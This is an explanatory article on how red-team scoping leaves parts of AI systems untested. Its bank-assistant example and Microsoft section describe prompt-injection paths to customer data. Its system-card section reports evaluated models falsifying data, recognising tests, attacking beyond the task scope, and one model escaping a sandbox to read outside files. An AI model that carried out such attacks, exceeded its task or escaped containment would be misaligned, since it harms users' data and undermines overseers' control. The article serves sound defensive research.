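# How Scoping Decisions in AI Red Teaming Leave Risks Untested

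## What is a red-team scope, and what is there to test in an AI system?

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or deliberately looking for ways it can fail. AI developers use it to find out how a model might do harm or let an attacker in, and firms that build products on those models can do the same. Each exercise has a scope, a written list of what the testers may target, what methods they may use, when they may test and what access they have. Anything the list omits goes untested in that exercise and may not be tested elsewhere.

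The term "red team" comes from the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using teams of mock attackers to assess classified computer systems (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). In 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that date.

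### Terms from computer security

The term "red team" has a fairly settled meaning among security professionals. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) online glossary, *red team* describes a group authorised to imitate a possible adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work "in an operational environment". NIST defines the term more loosely for AI. Its *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry covers any "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, and adds that testers often work with the system's developers and under controlled conditions. This definition leaves out both the adversary and the operational environment. A team imitating a particular attacker can base its scope on what that attacker could reach, but a general search for flaws has no such limit, so someone has to choose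 one.

People in the AI field use the term "red team" in different ways. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, says many people take an AI red team to be a group that tries to make a model produce unwanted output. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines red teaming more widely, as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, but adds that AI red teams often look for inputs that induce bad behaviour. A lexicon on ai.mil, the US Defense Department's AI site, calls the phrase an "evolving term" for a number of different exercises. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six public cases, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, surveyed the research literature, and found no consensus on scope, structure or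 criteria for success. Only a definition that includes both imitating an attacker and deliberately searching for failures covers everything now called AI red teaming.

A penetration test is narrower. Authorised testers try to break into named computer systems to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual method, and newer guidance on AI still recommends this old NIST manual. During planning, the testers and the organisation agree on rules and goals without touching any machine. During discovery, the testers collect addresses, names and software versions and compare them with databases of known vulnerabilities. Then they attack. A successful break-in often gives them only partial access, which they use to find further targets and attack again. They report throughout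 the test. According to the manual, most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one would.

The two practices overlap, but a penetration tester tends to start from a list of systems, while a red team ideally starts from a threat model. The threat model states who might cause harm, by what means and to what end, and the team uses it to decide which systems matter. In the six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined, broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones.

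Scope is one part of a larger agreement called the rules of engagement. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry defines these as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before a test begins, that also authorise the team to carry out defined activities without asking again. In Scarfone and colleagues' template, the document lists the people involved, the hours of testing, the places testers may work from, the tools they may use, and the network addresses they may and may not attack. It also sets the conditions under which they must stop and includes an "exclude list" of every system they have no authority to touch. The leader of the test team and a senior manager of the organisation both sign it to confirm that they understand the test's boundaries.

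An exclusion is any component, method or condition that the scope leaves out. An exclude list records only the exclusions that somebody thought of. Others go unrecorded because nobody drawing up the scope had the component in mind, or because everyone assumed another department was responsible for it. People who read the results later can see a listed exclusion and ask who tests that part instead, but nothing on paper would prompt them to ask about an unlisted one.

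AI red teams follow this discipline unevenly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is best seen as a specialised branch of the older security practice, and that formal rules of engagement would make testers and developers more accountable to each other. For AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) already recommends a scope in the older style, with a named system, the surface open to attack, a set of scenarios and rules of engagement. Under the same method, each finding leads to an immediate fix, a structural change or an accepted risk. An excluded component produces no findings, so nobody has to decide whether to accept its risks.

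### A bank's support assistant and its six components

Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant for its customers. A customer asks about a card payment that she does not recognise. The application searches a store of documents for relevant passages and sends them to a language model, along with her question and the bank's standing instructions. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance one that opens a dispute. The application carries out any such request with a credential, a digital key that proves the assistant is allowed to use the tool. All of this software runs on chips in servers.

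| Component | Its part in the assistant | An example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Reads text and writes a reply or a request to use a tool | It explains to a customer how to commit fraud |
| The application and its instructions | Assembles the model's input, filters text and passes on requests | It forwards a request to a tool without checking it |
| The document store | Holds policies, leaflets and past cases for the application to search | It contains a page that an outsider has altered |
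| The tools and their credentials | Look up accounts, open disputes and issue small refunds | One key opens every customer's record |
| The servers and containers | Run the software; containers keep programs apart on a shared machine | They run an old program with a known flaw |
| The firmware and chips | Start and control the machine; firmware is low-level software beneath the operating system | The firmware carries malicious code that the operating system cannot see |

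Other guides divide such systems differently. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) also lists six parts in its worked example of a document-searching system: the fine-tuned model, the application, an integrated system, a plugin, internal knowledge and external knowledge. This list divides the software and data more finely than the table does, but it has no separate entries for servers, firmware or chips. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, has four areas: the model, the implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour at runtime. Servers, firmware and chips at least fall under its infrastructure heading. A part without its own entry is easy to leave out of scope without saying so. The Japanese example also explicitly excludes the data used to train and fine-tune the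 model, since the maker of a commercial model may not disclose it.

Two other things can fall outside a scope, though neither is a component. One is the deployment context, meaning who uses the model, for what tasks and for how long, and the organisation and safeguards around it. The bank's assistant might behave well when a tester asks one simple question in English, but badly when a frightened customer switches between two languages over forty messages. A scope that allows only short scripted conversations excludes the customer's case, even if it includes all six components.

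The other is the test environment, meaning the machines, networks and accounts the evaluation runs on, including any sandbox (an enclosure meant to keep the test away from real systems). The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between testing in live operation, in a staging copy built to resemble it, and in the development environment, and warns that results from the last two may differ from those in the live system. Even a live test can alter what it measures, because the testers may ask the organisation to silence alarms during the test. The test environment is also a computer system with credentials and network connections, so it can have flaws of its own, which testers will not look for if they regard it only as equipment.

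### Testing the model and testing the system

A model-level test examines the model's outputs in isolation, usually through prompts. For the bank's assistant, testers might send the model several thousand messages asking for help with money laundering, first directly, then as a role-play, then in code or in another language. They read the replies, or have a program score them, and count how many requests the model answered when it should have refused. The test involves no accounts, document store or refunds, so the company that made the model could run all of it before the bank became a customer.

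A system-level test examines the model together with the software, tools, data, infrastructure and people around it. In the bank's system, the testers might place a page in the document store with a hidden instruction to look up a different customer's account. They would then log in as an ordinary customer and ask a harmless question that brings the page up. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions in the material it reads as if its user had given them. The testers would watch whether the model requests the lookup, whether the application forwards the request, whether the credential permits it and whether anyone at the bank notices. They would judge the attack's success by whether data left the bank. Testing software has begun to cover a model's actions as well as its text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Microsoft's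 PyRIT, which can score both tool calls and text.

Testers following the Japan AI Safety Institute's method do the two kinds of test in sequence. They first try known attack prompts one by one to see which work, then adapt the successful ones to the particular system, and finally run them against the whole system. In one of the guide's scenarios, a model writes commands for a computer's operating system. The testers must check whether a malicious prompt gets past the input filters, whether the model then writes a harmful command, and whether the system executes it. If they tested the model alone, they could answer only the second question. The institute therefore points out that a well-tested model from an outside supplier does not guarantee the security of the system around it.

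Majumdar and colleagues similarly distinguish "micro-level" from "macro-level" red teaming, but their macro level is broader than a system-level test. It covers a product from the first idea to its retirement and includes asking whether the problem needs AI at all. CSET reported in 2025 that most exercises still tested individual models in isolation.

### Boundary gaps

A boundary gap is a risk that no test covers, either because it lies outside every scope or because it needs parts from two scopes at once.

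The simpler form is a part that nobody tests. The developer tests the model, the bank's AI team tests the application, the document store and the tools, and the security department arranges a yearly penetration test of the servers. None of them tests the firmware on those servers. Each team may assume the hardware supplier handles it, and the supplier may assume the bank does.

A boundary gap can also be a path across two parts that were tested separately. For example, the model's testers might find that it sometimes obeys instructions in documents. They rate this as minor because the only result in their test was odd text. The tools' testers find that the assistant's credential can open any customer's record. They also rate this as minor, because only the application holds the credential and it has only used it to open the record of the customer in the conversation. Both ratings are reasonable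 within their scopes, but an attacker could combine the two flaws to steal customer data with one altered document.

Software testers knew about this problem long before language models. Scarfone and colleagues warned in 2008 that reading source code, though efficient, cannot reveal security defects in the interfaces between components or problems that arise during installation and configuration. They advised testing the running program from outside to check how components interact. The two kinds of gap also need different fixes. Adding the firmware to someone's scope closes the first gap. In the second case, every part is already in a scope, but only a test that includes both parts together would follow the path from one to the other.

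### When is a failure a scoping failure?

After an incident it is easy to say that the testers should have looked in the place where things went wrong. Three questions help to separate failures that a scope caused from failures that merely happened outside one:

1. Was the part, or the path between parts, outside the scope?
2. Would a test that included it plausibly have found the flaw?
3. Did no other testing programme cover it?

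An incident is a scoping failure only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Suppose an intruder enters the bank's servers through a widely known flaw in an old program and copies the assistant's credential, and the red team had permission to use only the chat window. The servers were out of scope, and a routine comparison of software versions with a vulnerability database would very probably have exposed the flaw. But if the yearly penetration test had reported the flaw in March and nobody had installed the update, the bank's failure was one of repair, because a red team with a wider scope would only have reported a flaw the bank already knew about.

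The second question helps avoid judging the test in hindsight. If the intruder had used a flaw that no one had yet discovered, an ordinary test of a few weeks might have missed it, whether or not it was in scope. Testers often miss things that are in scope. Feffer and colleagues describe participants with limited time who kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested although the scope did not exclude them. Chance also affects tests of language models, since the same input can produce different outputs, and an attack that fails during the exercise may work a month later.

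To answer the third question, an outsider needs to know everything else a company tested, and companies seldom publish that. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red-team exercises. The organisers had released specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of their six cases, and a full set of attacks (38,961) in only one. They also caution that firms may carry out other evaluations in private. CSET considers some of this secrecy understandable, because details of a test can reveal proprietary information or help an attacker. The lack of a published test is therefore weak evidence that no test took place. When public evidence leaves the third question open, as it often does, a case that passes the first two is only a possible scoping failure.

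## Who sets the scope, and why are parts left out?

The organisation that orders a test usually writes the first version of its scope. The testers then ask for changes, and anyone else who owns part of the target can refuse permission to test it. The final scope depends on what the organisation wants to know, who owns each part of the target, what might break, and how much time and money there is.

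### From a question to a signed scope

The NIST manual by Scarfone and colleagues and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) both cover this planning in detail. According to PTES's *FAQ*, security practitioners began the standard in 2009 after a discussion about whether penetration testing had any value. For AI, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has planned tests by outsiders since 2022. Staff choose testers to suit the goals and priority areas, decide which versions of the model or system the testers will get, give them interfaces and instructions, and turn the results into repeatable evaluations.

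Planning starts with the question the test should answer. An organisation may want to check that it complies with a rule, find exploitable weaknesses in a group of systems, or see how well its staff detect and handle an attack. If the bank from the earlier example wants to know whether its staff would notice an intruder, it has to keep the test secret from them, but it can tell them about the test if it only wants a list of flaws. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* treats compliance as a secondary goal. A test required by the card-payment industry will concentrate on card numbers, but losing something else might hurt the client more.

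The next choice is the threat model, which CSET says "bounds the scope of the evaluation" because it determines which tests are allowed and which results count as harmful. In one of CSET's examples, a company assistant can read and send email, and an attacker uses a prompt injection to make it send out private data. Testers who work from this threat model will study incoming messages and outgoing data, but they have no reason to check whether the assistant might destroy the company's files while doing a task for an honest employee.

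For each area of testing, OpenAI's planners ideally ask what the risk is, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. Its internal teams generally draw up the first list of priorities, since they know how the model was built and have seen the early results. Outside experts start from that list and can refine or widen it.

In a conventional test, the two sides then list the targets. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of putting a payroll database on the exclude list because the organisation considers it too important for a particular kind of test. Some clients don't want to supply a list and would rather the testers find the network themselves, as a real attacker would. PTES says this would be ideal but still requires explicit address ranges for legal reasons. It also tells testers to check that the client owns its mail server, its firewall and the hardware that hosts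 its website.

Testers also need some level of access. In an outsider scenario they may receive nothing except a range of addresses, while in an insider scenario they start with the account of an ordinary employee or an administrator. Ahmad and colleagues list four kinds of access to an AI model:

- an early version without safety measures
- a version with some of them, such as trained refusals
- a pre-release version with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system
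- the released product

The early versions show what the model can do before safeguards are added, but their safety results won't match the product's. OpenAI's paper counts hardware as part of an AI system, yet all four entries on the list are stages of a model and its safeguards. The list is only illustrative, but a team that chose what to test from it would leave out the servers.

The agreement on methods should state unambiguously what testers may not do, such as create or change files. It should also cover what they do after a successful break-in. PTES has testers ask in advance whether they should then look for further flaws on the same machine or try to take full control of it. If the client tells them to stop at the first machine, the test excludes every route from it to other machines, even when all the machines are on the target list.

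Price and time limit the work further. In an example from PTES, a client offers $100,000 for a test of 100 addresses, or $1,000 each. A firm that charges another client the same $1,000 to test one critical application has undercharged for a much harder job and has a motive to leave it incomplete. PTES recommends adding 20% to any time estimate to allow for interruptions, and setting a fixed end date. If an organisation lacks the resources for a planned assessment, Scarfone and colleagues advise it to find more or consider reducing the scope.

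The stop conditions should cover damage to the network and the discovery of a real intruder, and name someone authorized to halt and restart the test. Some limits apply to the attack itself. For example, testers who reach a database of medical records can prove they got in by photographing its structure and file permissions, without opening any record.

Finally, the client signs the permission to test. Under PTES, no testing may begin before this, and the signed permission also protects the testers from liability if a system crashes. After that, the scope is hard to change. Scarfone and colleagues require permission for any departure from the plan, normally in writing and from the person who signed the plan. A tester who notices a promising route into an unlisted server halfway through the test has to ask before following it, and the test may end before the answer comes.

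OpenAI's four steps don't include listing forbidden systems, setting conditions for stopping the test or getting consent from other owners. These omissions matter little when OpenAI owns the model and outsiders only send it prompts, but they would matter a great deal in a test of the bank's assistant, whose parts belong to several companies.

### Permission from every owner

A client can authorise attacks only on what it owns or controls. PTES states that clients "do not speak for their third party providers". If part of a system sits on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The same applies to a machine that several organisations share, where an attack on one customer's software might expose another's data. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each publish rules for tests on their clouds, according to the handbook *Learn Penetration Testing*.

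The bank can therefore give permission for tests of its own application and documents. It can't authorise a break-in at the company that supplies the model, or an attack on the management systems of its cloud host. It may own none of the chips and have no right to inspect their firmware. Each supplier can refuse or allow only certain methods, and the time set aside for a short test may run out before the lawyers agree on terms. In a similar case involving web hosting, PTES advises testers to tell the client that the test will cover only the web application and won't find flaws in the underlying infrastructure, which an attacker could use to get into the application.

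A case in Iowa shows what can happen when nobody has settled who may authorize a test. In 2019 the state's Judicial Branch hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings and computer systems. The contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff and follow employees through doors, but not to force doors open or tamper with alarms, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported.

Soon after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, found an unlocked door at the Dallas County courthouse. They let it lock shut, then opened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack. An alarm went off and they waited for the police. They showed the deputies who arrived a letter of authorisation with the phone numbers of state employees. The deputies made some calls and seemed satisfied.

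Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He thought using the cutting board broke the ban on forcing doors. One contact named in the letter had not answered the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. Leonard had the men arrested. They spent nearly 24 hours in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools, and got out on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020.

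The two sides disagreed about what the scope allowed. The Judicial Branch stated that the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. In *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers insist that their instructions covered five sites and specifically requested covert entry after hours. A law firm that the courts hired to investigate found the contract ambiguous on this point and found no bad faith on either side.

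The investigators thought the greatest problem was that the state court officials and Coalfire had not considered the counties, which provide security for their own courthouses. According to the Associated Press (2019), they concluded that the state courts apparently controlled security in the parts of the building they oversaw, but they couldn't say whether this control extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. A tester has to pass through the rest of the building to reach those rooms, so even a clear contract with the state might not have covered the way in.

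Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had not known that the state owned some things and the county owned others. He said Coalfire would typically accept an instruction from a client's chief security officer to test certain network addresses as sufficient permission, but was now asking when a lawyer should review such requests. Chris Nickerson, a security consultant and co-founder of PTES, criticised the firm's planning and contract management, though he also said the industry had no good standard for such engagements.

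The testers' lawsuit against the county and the sheriff ended on 21 January 2026 with a settlement of $600,000. Their lawyer announced the terms (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*), and Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reported the same sum. DeMercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but the terms Diaz describes only require the defendants to pay and the two men to drop the case and release their claims. The terms don't establish who may authorise a test of an Iowa courthouse.

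The dispute also led Iowa's Supreme Court, in October 2019, to bar security testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. The court also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and gave sheriffs a say. As a result, testers can no longer test how far a burglar would get at night.

### Fragile systems, scarce skills and short deadlines

Sometimes the owner could give permission but is afraid of breaking something. Penetration testers use real attacks, which can interrupt a service or expose personal data on a live system. If a tester tricks the bank's assistant into issuing refunds, real money may leave real accounts. Testers can avoid this by attacking a staging copy filled with invented customers, but the results may not carry over to the live system. The assistant's credential in the copy might open only ten invented accounts, while the live credential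 opens every account at the bank. A reassuring result would then apply only to the copy's credential, which no customer depends on.

A component can be left out because the testers lack the skills to examine it, even if no one objects to testing it. Security testers know networks, firewalls and operating systems, but Scarfone and colleagues note that they may be unable to test industrial control systems safely without a specialist. AI red teams recruit for other kinds of knowledge. OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for its image generator, DALL-E 3. A biologist on such a team can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, but probably wouldn't know how to examine a server. If the bank pays for its AI tests and its server tests from separate budgets, each department will tend to hire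 the people it knows and leave the remaining components to the other department.

The testers' software narrows the work in a similar way. In a survey of 23 resources for AI red teaming, CSET found that 18 could run tests directly against a model. Some come with a fixed set of prompts and therefore a fixed threat model. Others let testers build their own tests, but only if they can write code. A team that can't write code has to use the threat model the tool's developer had in mind.

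Cheaper testers often work under tighter limits. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers had limited time and reached the models only through an API, which lets software send requests and receive replies, while subject experts had fewer restrictions. The researchers propose that organisers ask whether testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. For example, a crowdworker with an hour cannot closely imitate a state-backed group that can spend months on an attack.

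The organisation under test also has a conflict of interest, because it usually pays for the work and approves the scope. Its managers may not want a weak component examined just before a product launch. Testing firms have their own reasons not to insist, since PTES tells them that existing customers are their best source of future work. OpenAI values outside testers partly because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, but its own staff still choose the initial priorities and the versions to be tested. These incentives give people a motive to leave parts out, but don't prove that they act on it. A client may also leave something out because it doesn't understand its own system well enough, and PTES reports that clients often don't know what they need tested.

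Some access is too sensitive to give to outsiders. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Internal systems may hold customer data or trade secrets. Test findings are sensitive too, since a new way around a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. Ahmad and colleagues say that intellectual property or legal concerns can make external testing impractical, so an internal team may do the work instead. They consider the four kinds of access enough to assess the risks of deployment, and see deeper access as useful mainly for other research. This is reasonable if the threat model is a hostile user, but testing for an intruder inside the developer's network requires access to that network, or at least a realistic copy of it.

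Release dates leave the least time for the tests that come last. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that an organisation with little time may have to run an automated scan for known vulnerabilities instead of a penetration test. For AI products, the system-level test is the most likely to be cut short, because the system is finished after the model. Ahmad and colleagues note that even a pre-release version with safeguards may lack the monitoring and enforcement that the final product will have. Testers can examine the complete system after release, but by then the public is using it. To test it earlier, a developer would have to delay the launch after finishing the system, and every week of delay costs money. The product also keeps changing after release, so the results go out of date.

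### The case for a narrow scope

Many exclusions are sensible, because a bank that wants thorough findings has to choose which threat to test first. Suppose the bank can pay for 30 days of testing. If the testers divide these equally among the assistant's six components, each gets five days, including the time needed to learn how it works. If they spend all 30 on the tools and credentials, they can try unusual attacks, follow up partial successes and return to attacks that failed. CSET makes the same argument using the example of a bank vault. A red team posing as cat burglars needs lockpicks and rope, while one posing as confidence tricksters needs personnel files and would look suspicious carrying lockpicks.

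A fixed scope also makes results comparable. If testers send the same 5,000 prompts to two versions of a model under the same conditions, a drop in the number of harmful answers probably reflects a change in the model. If the second test also included the document store and the tools, nobody could tell whether the model or the wider scope caused the difference. Similarly, Scarfone and colleagues point out that testers can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly.

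Legal safety is a third reason. Limiting tests to a short list of systems, with signed permission from every owner, protects the testers from arrest and lawsuits and other people's property from damage. Scarfone and colleagues warn that inexperienced testers can harm an organisation's systems, so a team that knows language models but not servers should probably not test the servers.

Sometimes an exclusion makes almost no difference to what a test finds. If a company centrally manages thousands of machines with similar configurations, scanning a small sample may be nearly as effective as scanning them all, because the untested machines resemble the tested ones. This reasoning doesn't extend to parts of different kinds. For example, a thousand tests of the bank's model reveal nothing about the firmware on its servers.

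For such parts, the argument for a narrow scope holds only if someone else actually tests them. The bank's AI red team can leave out the servers if the security department's penetration test covers the machines the assistant runs on, is recent enough to reflect their current state, and allowed more than an external scan. Someone must also have permission to follow an attack from the assistant into those machines, or the path between them will remain a boundary gap.

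A contract that makes the cloud host responsible for hardware security doesn't meet this condition, because it isn't evidence that anyone has tested the hardware. The bank needs to know which machines the host tested, when and how it tested them, and whether it fixed the problems it found. If the host will say only that its hardware is secure, the bank should record the firmware as untested.

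## What do published AI red-team exercises cover and exclude?

Outsiders rely on what a company and its testers publish to learn which parts of an AI system were tested. Microsoft has described several years of its red team's work, and OpenAI has reported what outside groups did with GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. These accounts cover models and the filters around them much more than the machines that run them.

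### Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The team breaks each attack down into the same five elements:

- the system under test
- the actor, meaning the person the testers imitate, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user
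- the tactics, techniques and procedures they use
- the weakness that lets the attack work
- the impact, such as stolen data or harmful text

In the paper's example, a scammer emails a prompt injection to someone whose AI assistant summarises incoming mail. The assistant then shows the victim a malicious link, and the impact depends on what the link does. None of the five elements covers what the testers did not test, so a reader learns what they attacked but has to guess what they excluded.

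The team first asks what harm could follow from a product's use, then looks for ways someone could cause it. This tends to take testers across several components, because reaching private data seldom involves the model alone. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. They used another injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, then ran the script and extracted private user data.

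According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, which are assistants built into other software. About three quarters were therefore systems built around a model, whereas CSET found that most exercises in the field tested models in isolation. The percentages don't show how much of each product the testers examined, however, and four of the five published case studies place the weakness in the model, for instance in its safety training. The other concerns conventional software, an outdated video component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources.

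Bullwinkel and colleagues give reasons for a few exclusions. A small model may not understand text encoded in a format such as base64, so they consider it a waste to test one with encoded attacks. They also leave standard safety benchmarks to partner teams. A reader can check the first reason and ask the partner teams for their results. In July 2026, Microsoft described an External Red Team Alliance with universities and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). The alliance could widen the range of languages and users that Microsoft's tests cover.

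### What outside testers could reach in GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a developer's report on a model and its safety tests. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Several outside groups tested it under different conditions.

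Some tests ran without the safeguards that customers' requests pass through. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured Astra's biological capabilities with OpenAI's production classifiers, which detect and block dangerous content, switched off. It also examined a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. SecureBio then tested a safeguarded configuration, which refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI also ran its main tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse) without production safeguards, and notes that these tests measure only one layer of its defences.

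Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, kept the safeguards on and tried 1,810 selected prompt injections in coding, tool use and computer use. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time. In OpenAI's internal tests of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, but that figure is an average per query rather than a result over repeated attempts. If each of 15 attempts had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the combined chance would be only about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist. The result over repeated attempts is more relevant to the bank from the earlier example, whose attacker can alter many documents.

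Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks with more access than a customer has. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. The internal testers could read the safeguard policies and Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. One part of their work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The difference in results could come from this access, the computing power, or the criteria for counting a jailbreak. Still, it suggests that an outside team's failure to find a jailbreak is weak evidence about an attacker with more information or computing power.

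Some groups had little time for testing. Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage by Astra, and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples showed signs that it recognised it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the limited time.

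The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported having limited time to study how well people could monitor Astra. It completed four evaluations, but the model did not act as an agent in any of them. AISI listed this as a limitation, and it matters because customers use Astra to take actions.

In another evaluation, AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models generated every tool response, and Astra could not reach any real network or system. When the challenge's written scope didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the scope ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI cautions that Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real system.

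Irregular, a security lab, tested Astra's ability to attack real software and hardware from sandboxes without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, successfully attacking browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. The test measured the model's skill against other targets, so it didn't show whether anyone could break into the servers that run Astra.

### Coverage by component

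The table compares Microsoft's programme with these outside tests across the six components of the bank's assistant, plus the deployment context and the test environment. "Tested" means the published account describes an attack on or through a part, or a measurement of how it behaved. "Excluded" means the account describes the part as switched off, simulated or left out. A dash means the account mentions neither a test nor an exclusion. Safeguards outside the model count as part of the application. The deployment context counts as tested if the exercise imitated a particular kind of user or workplace, even in simulation.

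| Exercise | Model | Application | Documents | Tools and credentials | Servers and containers | Firmware and chips | Deployment context | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI Red Team, 2021–2024 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | – | Tested | – |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | – | – | – | – |
| Four private organisations, jailbreaks | Tested | Tested | – | – | – | – | – | – |
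| SecureBio, capabilities | Tested | Excluded | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SecureBio, safeguards | Tested | Tested | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Apollo Research, deception and sabotage | Tested | – | – | – | – | – | Tested | – |
| AISI, attacks outside the task | Tested | – | – | Excluded | Excluded | – | Tested | – |
| AISI, monitoring | Tested | Tested | – | Excluded | – | – | – | – |
| Irregular, hacking ability | Tested | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

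Every exercise tested the model, but no published account describes a test of the firmware beneath it or of the environment in which the test ran. Only Microsoft's row includes servers. That row combines more than 80 operations, so a "Tested" cell may reflect a test of only one product, and the row does not show that Microsoft tested all six parts in any single operation.

OpenAI ran one internal evaluation, Sandbox Bench, that came close to testing an environment. It gave Astra 22 challenges involving software similar to components of OpenAI's internal systems: runtimes that execute code, programs that read files, and proxies that control outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines provide further layers. The benchmark shows that the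 first layer is weak against Astra, but not how well the outer layers would contain it.

Testing a model can also reveal flaws in the test environment. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an outside partner had seen its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

### Anthropic's two products and Google's unnamed testers

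Anthropic sells the same model under two names, so testers have to know which product a result applies to. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of Mythos therefore provides little evidence of how well Fable's safeguards would prevent misuse by the public.

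The safeguards can also send requests to a different model. In June 2026 Anthropic explained that when Fable 5's classifiers detected cybersecurity work, they passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests of version 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If so, a red team that attacked only the new model would have missed all of them.

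Anthropic had both outsiders and its own staff test Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but outside access can change from one release to the next. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that AISI had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. Other testers may have run the kinds of test that AISI would have run, but if they didn't, the model was released without them.

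Google makes a looser commitment to outside testing. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate". After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company had not named its outside testers. He argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release. Without their names, people outside Google also cannot ask the testers what they had permission to test.

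### Subjects left out of a test

A scope can also leave out a kind of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an advocacy group's comparison of eight companies, found that Anthropic prioritised biological risks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no internal or external evaluations of chemical risk. OpenAI made a similar choice for Astra. It prioritises biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for a combined "biological and chemical" category. This ranking is sensible when time is limited, but the combined rating then rests mainly on questions about viruses, proteins and laboratory biology, and a model could improve at chemistry without changing those scores much.

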